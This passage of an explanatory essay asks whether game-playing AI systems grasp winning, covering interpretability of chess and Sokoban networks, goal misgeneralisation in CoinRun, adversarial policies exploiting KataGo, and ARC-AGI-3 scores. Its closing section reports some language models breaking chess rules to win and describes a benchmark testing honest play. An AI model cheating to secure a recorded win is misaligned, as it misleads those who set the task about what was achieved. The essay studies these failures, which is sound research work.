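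These ideas concern how to reach good positions, so they are also features correlated with winning. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero and the grandmasters have different objectives. Training pushes AlphaZero to evaluate positions accurately, assuming both sides play as well as possible. A human player may choose a weaker move because a particular opponent is likely to answer it badly. That player is thinking about how to beat someone, and an estimate of the result under best play does not include this.

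### Looking ahead to checkmate

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the program's neural network with the search removed. The network still plays at a high level on its own. It keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activity for one square at a time.

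In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate from h4. In the middle layers, activity at h4 mattered most for the knight move, although no piece would land there for another two moves. Across about 22,500 puzzles, patching the square of this later move typically had a large effect. In one layer, it reduced the odds of the right first move by enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%, compared with about 37% for patching the most influential of the ordinary squares.

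Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero was enough to cut a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less. A probe could predict the later move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

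This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but weaker evidence that it has a concept of winning, because looking ahead also helps a player capture a queen, and many of the puzzles don't end in mate. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, compared lines that end in checkmate with lines that don't. The component that carries information back mattered more in the mating lines, and another component in the same layer was more active in the others. One wouldn't expect this difference if the network registered only how good a line was. But mating lines also tend to contain more checks and more moves near the enemy king, and the components may be responding to those features.

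Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. In puzzles with two good first moves, disrupting what the network had stored about one line often made it favour the other, so it seems to consider more than one continuation. Cruz says these results can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The disagreement continues, and an online reply to the 2024 work is titled *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

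According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of Leela learned to match the searches of an earlier version rather than learning from its own games. On Butlin's account of agency, a program that learns by copying an expert's moves has no goal, so a network could look ahead to checkmate without having checkmate as a goal.

### Finding a mate and playing something else

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that Leela's network sometimes finds a checkmate but doesn't play it. If the network treated checkmate as its goal, it should play any mate it finds. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", it had the right move at some intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. Of these puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate.

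The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. The later moves of the winning line could be read from inside the network and affected its output, and if somebody played the right first move for the network, it favoured the right moves from then on. But 87.3% of the solutions gave up material, and the network usually preferred a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were favouring safe moves. They steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had been getting wrong and fail 129 that it had been getting right. The training target was not at fault, because it would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, on average, if these positions had come up in training. The network seems to have learned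 a preference for safe moves that works in most games and applied it in positions where it doesn't work.

A person who understands checkmate knows that it ends the game, so threats against her own king stop mattering once she delivers it. The network seems to treat a line that leads to mate as one factor among several, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it. People also avoid sound sacrifices, but usually because they aren't sure the sacrifice works.

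The network's two outputs, its choice of move and its estimate of the result, also conflict. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate is better after the right move than after the move the network chooses. When Sandmann and colleagues restored the search and gave it enough time, the program found the right moves again. "It is trying to win" therefore describes the program with its search better than it describes the network alone.

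### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a marked square. There is no opponent, and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Reinforcement learners usually receive a small penalty for each step, a reward for each box that reaches a marked square and a larger one for finishing the level.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards, without any built-in search. They trained probes to read from the network's activity whether it would push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes' combined readings showed a route for each box before the first push, and the routes improved when the network had more time to compute. When the researchers changed the activity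 to represent a different route, the network tended to follow it.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same kind and found that it sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions. This gave it extra time to compute, which helped it solve more levels, even though each step slightly reduced its reward.

The Sokoban studies provide clearer evidence of plans than the chess studies do, because the researchers could insert a plan and watch the network carry it out. These plans are routes for boxes, and a network with a route for every box will finish the level whether or not it represents the level being finished. Since each box earns its own reward, training doesn't force the network to treat the finished level as a single goal. The studies therefore show that the network represents ways to win, but they don't test whether it represents the win condition.

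### A search that runs past the end of the game

Every version of AlphaZero has the rules of the game available during its search. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without them, using a learned model that takes an internal state and a move and produces the next internal state and an estimate of the return.

MuZero's search gives terminal states no special treatment, so it can run past a checkmate and consider further moves in a game that is already over. In training, the designers treated the end of a game as a state that the game never leaves, so the network learns to predict the same value at every later step.

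This suggests that the model might represent the end of a won game as a state where the return will be +1 whatever anyone does next. In a position that is merely winning, the estimated return may also be close to +1, but a blunder can still lower it. When people say that a game is over, part of what they mean is that no later move makes a difference. MuZero could capture that part entirely in terms of expected return, without representing the king or why it can't escape.

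That is only an inference from how the designers trained it, and a model may not learn everything it is trained to learn. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei et al., 2024) examined versions of MuZero trained so that their internal states could be turned back into boards, and found that the model became less accurate the further ahead it looked. MuZero still played well because its search corrected many of the errors. A search that reaches a distant checkmate may therefore rely on a rather inaccurate version of the board.

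### A network that never had to win

Othello-GPT learned without any reward. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. For one version, they used about 20 million games of random legal moves, so none of the moves were chosen to win. They didn't give the network the rules or a picture of the board.

Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello almost without error, and researchers could use probes to read the contents of each square from its activity. When they changed the activity to represent a different board, its predictions changed to moves legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that a weighted sum of the activity is enough to read the board, as long as the probe labels squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" rather than by black and white.

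Chess networks like AlphaZero's receive the board as input, so it isn't surprising when a probe can read the pieces from them. Othello-GPT had to work out the board from the moves, and it did so only because the board determines which moves are legal. A network can therefore develop a detailed representation of a game without being trained to win.

A probe for "I have won" would probably also do well on Othello-GPT, even though who won made no difference to the network's training. The player with more discs at the end of Othello wins, so a probe could add 1 for each square represented as "mine" and subtract 1 for each represented as "yours", and the sign of the final total would show who had won. This calculation is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could do it. A high score for the same probe on a network trained to win would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that the network had learned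 what it was trained to achieve.

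## How systems behave when the game, the goal or the rules change

A probe could probably decode "I have won" from a network that never had to win, so evidence from inside a network needs support from behaviour. Behaviour is most informative when researchers change the goal, move the reward, alter the scoring or leave out the instructions. They have done all of these, mostly to test how capable or reliable their systems are.

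### Eleven new goals for Frostbite

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out. Fish are worth extra points, and hazards such as polar bears are fatal.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how people and DQN learn Frostbite. DQN had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but it was bad at this one. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes of practice both had beaten the professional's average.

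Improved versions of DQN soon reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, so the gap in scores no longer says much. The paper's list of eleven new goals is more useful. Lake and colleagues point out that someone who has learned Frostbite can adopt any of these goals with little or no retraining. For example, she can try to:

- get the lowest possible score
- get as close as possible to 300 points without going over
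- beat a friend, but only just, so as not to embarrass them
- finish each level at the last possible moment
- touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once
- teach a friend to play efficiently

DQN estimates how much reward will follow each joystick action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A programmer could make it play badly by having it pick the lowest. But each estimate is based on DQN playing well from then on, so the estimates are a poor guide to planning a loss. The noughts-and-crosses learner has the same problem. If O picked its lowest numbers, it would repeat its blunder on the top right square, but the 0 for its opening move wouldn't help it reach a position where it could blunder. DQN's estimates wouldn't help it win narrowly over a friend either, because the friend's score never affected the reward.

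Lake and colleagues concluded that changing DQN's goal without retraining it would have "devastating consequences" for its performance. They didn't report an experiment testing this, but their argument from how the network works is strong.

A reviewer objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, because people arrive with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was another way of putting their point. Someone trying to beat a friend by a small margin is applying a concept of winning that she had before she saw Frostbite. If she succeeds, that is good evidence that she has the concept, because she has to know what a win takes to stop just past it. Failure is weaker evidence that she lacks it, since a beginner who keeps falling in the water can't control her margin of victory even if she knows what winning is.

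### Agents that take their goal as an input

Researchers have since built many goal-conditioned agents, which receive a description of the goal along with the state. The trainer gives the agent many different goals and rewards it for reaching the current one.

The Decision Transformer, a network from 2021, uses the return, or total reward, as its goal. It learns from recordings of earlier play to predict which action a player took, given the total reward the player went on to collect. A user can then ask it for a particular total. In the Atari game Pong, each point won counts as +1 and each point lost as −1, so asking for a total of 3 in a game to 21 means asking for a 21–18 win. The network's totals in Pong closely matched the ones requested. It can therefore win narrowly on request, but only because the return in Pong is the winning margin. A user could not use the same input to request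 a goal that the return doesn't measure, such as touching every ice floe once.

DeepMind's XLand agents, also from 2021, could take a wider range of goals. They played in a simulated three-dimensional world, where each goal combined simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or out of an opponent's sight. After training on hundreds of thousands of games, the agents could make progress in some games that weren't in their training, including versions of hide and seek. DeepMind's SIMA (2024) follows short instructions in ordinary English in several commercial video games.

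A current language model will accept any of the goals on Lake's list as a written instruction, though it may not be able to carry it out in Frostbite. So the list no longer separates people from machines in general, only systems that can take up a new goal from systems like DQN, which can apply their skill only to the goal they were trained on. XLand's agents are in between, since they could pursue new combinations of relations but not a goal that needed a new relation.

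### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. The coin was always at the far right and was the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned the reward in training.

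Several goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. To tell two of these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

| Possible goal | When the coin is elsewhere | When the agent can walk through the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Has no reason to go through |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
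| Move right | Runs past the coin | Keeps going |
| What the agent did | Usually ran past the coin | Kept going all 114 times it reached the wall |

"Move right" fits the agent best overall, but it describes the actor, which chooses the agent's moves, better than the critic, which estimates the return and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the end wall. They were highest next to the wall, and across 950 images they didn't clearly depend on whether the coin was visible. The coin did have some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

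The agent seems to have made no mistake, because its training never distinguished the coin from the end of the level, and only the designers' intentions make the coin the right answer. This is why a high score in training can't show that an agent has learned the designer's win condition. But a person who noticed that she couldn't tell whether the coin or the end of the level had earned the points could pick up the coin on her way to the end, which the agent didn't do.

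Another objection is that a habit of running right is too simple to call a goal. Langosco and colleagues offer a test for this, which compares how well two kinds of model predict a system's path. One kind assumes the system is heading for some goal, and the other assumes it follows a fixed rule for each thing it sees. On made-up paths in a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the wrong square came from a system with a goal, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

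Goal misgeneralisation also appeared in other games. When agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when there were twice as many keys as chests, although half the keys were useless. A chess player who went on capturing pieces and forgot about checkmate would make a similar mistake.

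When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for it far more often in tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that was trained with the coin always at the end. ACE corrected its goal by continuing to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about reward there.

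An agent that goes to the coin wherever it is has learned that the coin matters regardless of its position. This is less than a concept of winning, because the agent might still fail in a game where the coin was worthless and the player had to reach a door to win.

### A win that depends on how one counts

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict replies while searching for its own moves.

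The adversary from the first attack won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. Yet Tony Wang, an amateur player and one of the researchers, beat the adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games published on the project's *Human games* page.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. The game ends when both players pass. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains how the adversary exploited this. It surrounded a small corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered some weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of those stones, but passed while they were still on the board. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

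The winner depended on the scoring rules. When people play Go, they usually agree at the end which stones are "dead", or unable to escape capture, and remove them. This is hard to automate, so programmers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which players must capture dead stones to remove them. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to stones of their colour.

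Suppose Black holds a corner of 60 points and White surrounds the other 301, which contain 40 white stones, 10 stray black stones and 251 empty points.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Players remove dead stones first | 60 | 301 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 60 + 10 = 70 | 40 |

If the empty points are all connected, each can be reached from both colours, so under Tromp-Taylor rules they count for neither player. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second, which isn't enough to change either result.

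Go players objected that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo deserved praise for playing as its human users would want rather than exploiting a technicality. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules and that its network receives the current rules as an input. The researcher added that KataGo would not have won these games under any of the rules it supports for this kind of scoring. Wang and colleagues also say that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for friendlier passing.

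Another commenter accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had been "trained to be aware" of the danger. The training rules automatically removed dead stones only if they were inside territory that the opponent couldn't take even with unlimited extra moves. Games decided by other dead stones may have been too rare for the network to learn from. A modest amount of search also solves the problem, because the program then checks what happens if both sides pass.

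The researchers were right about the official result, since the scoring rules were fixed before play and applied to both sides, but the critics were also right that the adversary hadn't achieved what a win at Go usually represents. People use "win" in both senses, as they do when discussing France's victory over Ireland. KataGo's network had the win condition as an input but didn't apply it. If a referee had told a human player that dead stones would stay on the board unless she captured them, she would have captured them before passing. KataGo can do the equivalent when it uses search, so the failure is in the network rather than the whole program.

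### Losing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer make it lose, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The fix also forced KataGo to play on in some positions where passing was the best move. They trained a new adversary against this version, and that adversary found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and drops only a move or so before the capture, when it is too late to save the group. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare.

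A "visit" is roughly one position examined in the search for a move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage.

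Nobody disputed who had won these games, but they are weaker evidence about KataGo's concept of winning than the passing games are, because a person can badly misjudge whether a group of stones is safe and still understand what she is trying to do. KataGo's estimate also fell once the capture was unavoidable, as it should. Unlike a person, KataGo didn't learn from these losses, because the researchers attacked a fixed network. It could lose the same way game after game, while a professional would presumably become suspicious of rings after one or two defeats.

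The adversary shows even more clearly the risk of judging a system by its results. It usually beats KataGo, which no person can beat in an ordinary game, but it loses to amateurs. It has learned how to beat KataGo and a few similar programs, and hardly anything else about Go.

### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting about one in every 1,250 of KataGo's training games from a position in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary could no longer win any of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo searched very little. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network when that network used 4,096 visits, still making rings but in a slightly different way.

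*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on these positions for longer. A retrained version of the ring attack still worked. A different adversary won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, in a situation where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built on a vision transformer, another type of network, was also vulnerable to the ring attack, so the weakness doesn't come from KataGo's type of network. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still gave these attacks as an example of flaws in programs of this kind.

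The repairs taught KataGo to handle particular shapes. A player who understood why the ring was in danger would expect a ring of a slightly different shape to be in danger too, and KataGo's trouble with the retrained adversary suggests that it hadn't learned this. It lacked an understanding of capture, but a system can lack that and still have the concept of winning.

### Games without instructions

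KataGo was always given the game it had to play. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out its goal without being told. Before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games would require.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of available actions, such as moving or clicking on a square. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or what completes a level. The player does see its progress through the levels. Later levels keep the same basic mechanics and add new ones, so what the player learned earlier remains useful.

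People given no instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, although this doesn't mean that every person solved every game. The best AI score at release was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision in April put the best score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages are not shares of games solved. For each completed level, the score is

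(actions a person needed ÷ actions the system needed)²

where the person is the second-best of ten first-time players. If she needed 10 actions, a system that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets only 1%. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. At release, the score for a level couldn't exceed 100%, though *VISTA* (2026) describes a version that allows up to 115% for beating the person.

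The penalty for extra actions matters because a system can complete some levels without any idea of the goal. It can keep a map of every situation it has reached and try each untried action there until the level ends. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) systematically explored an early set of six games, where a program could make up to 96,000 moves per game. A system that finishes in about as many actions as a person probably hasn't searched blindly.

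Scores rose quickly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On September 3, ARC Prize announced two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize doesn't seem to have published a higher score by early October.

### One model with two scores

The two scores come from different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passing it the grid, sending back its moves and managing its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

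TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort. Memory therefore made more difference than reasoning effort.

OpenAI had got a similar result in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings that preserved its reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official test.

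A harness can make a score misleading if it contains knowledge of the games. In an early test, a hand-built harness got Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

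His distinction seems right for the question of what a system understands. A model that remembers its own reasoning still has to work out what completes a level. People also keep their reasoning from one move to the next, and we wouldn't judge someone's grasp of a game by how well she played after forgetting everything but her notes. The 99.9% score is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can work out when memory isn't the obstacle, but it isn't comparable with other models' scores on the Standard harness.

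### Whether finding the goal shows the concept

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it probably wasn't searching blindly. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. To do this well, it had to work out what each game required, even though the games look quite different from one another. That is close to what a person does when she asks how to win an unfamiliar game, and the noughts-and-crosses learner can't do anything like it.

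It is unclear how unfamiliar the games were, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test of puzzle games on which the model improved much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Opus 5 seems to have relied on knowledge of the genre. People do this as well, and Lake and colleagues' reply to their reviewer applies here too, since nobody learns a new game from scratch.

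Some of the early gap between people and models on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from difficulty reading the grid rather than finding the goal. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, as closely as the puzzles allowed. In that form, people no longer needed fewer steps than models.

A second doubt is that the progress display shows the player when it has succeeded, because the level number goes up, much as a reward of +1 does for a learner. A system could look for whatever raises the number without having any further idea of winning. To test this, researchers could let the system play a few levels and then ask it to fail one on purpose in as few moves as possible, to say whether a recorded player was close to succeeding, or to keep playing after the display had stopped working. A person who had understood the game could do all three.

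The games also have no opponent, so success at ARC-AGI-3 is no evidence that a system understands that an opponent wants to win and will try to stop it. Success is good evidence of generality and of an ability to treat an unknown outcome as a goal. Failure would show little, because a system might know there was something to achieve but be unable to work out what it was.

### Judging games and playing them

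Another way to test a system is to describe a new game and ask about it before anyone plays. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), Katherine Collins and colleagues did this with more than 100 new board games, many of them variants of noughts and crosses. They asked language models how likely each side was to win and how much fun the game would be, then compared the answers with people's.

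To answer the question about winning, a model has to take a win condition it has just read and work out what would happen if both sides pursued it. The noughts-and-crosses learner couldn't do this, because it has no numbers for a game it hasn't played. Models trained to reason step by step generally agreed with people more than other language models did. But as their answers got closer to the mathematically correct ones, they agreed with people less, so disagreement with people isn't always a sign of poorer understanding. The models' judgements of fun were more erratic. A model could judge fun badly and still understand winning, because how fun a game is depends partly on what people enjoy about the struggle.

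In August 2025, Google's Kaggle Game Arena held a chess tournament between general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Earlier, the Chinese model Kimi K2 had lost to o3 because it kept proposing illegal moves. Kimi K2 could surely have explained how the pieces move and what checkmate is, so it probably failed because it lost track of the board, as someone playing blindfold chess for the first time would.

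Deliberate rule-breaking is more informative than accidental illegal moves. Some language models asked to win at chess have broken the rules to do so, and *CheatBench* (2026) includes chess and Go tasks that test whether a model wins honestly. If Suits was right that a cheat can't win, these models didn't do what they were asked, even if the program keeping score recorded a win.

That leaves two explanations for the model's behavior. It may have treated "win" as the name of a result to record, in which case it lacks the part of the concept that concerns how a win may be achieved. Or it may have known that it was breaking the rules and cared more about the result, as Thierry Henry did when he handled the ball. A researcher could ask the model whether an opponent who did the same thing would have won fairly. If it answered no, it probably didn't cheat out of ignorance of the rule. Similarly,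 a model that plays honestly might understand why the rules matter, or it might never have found a way around them.
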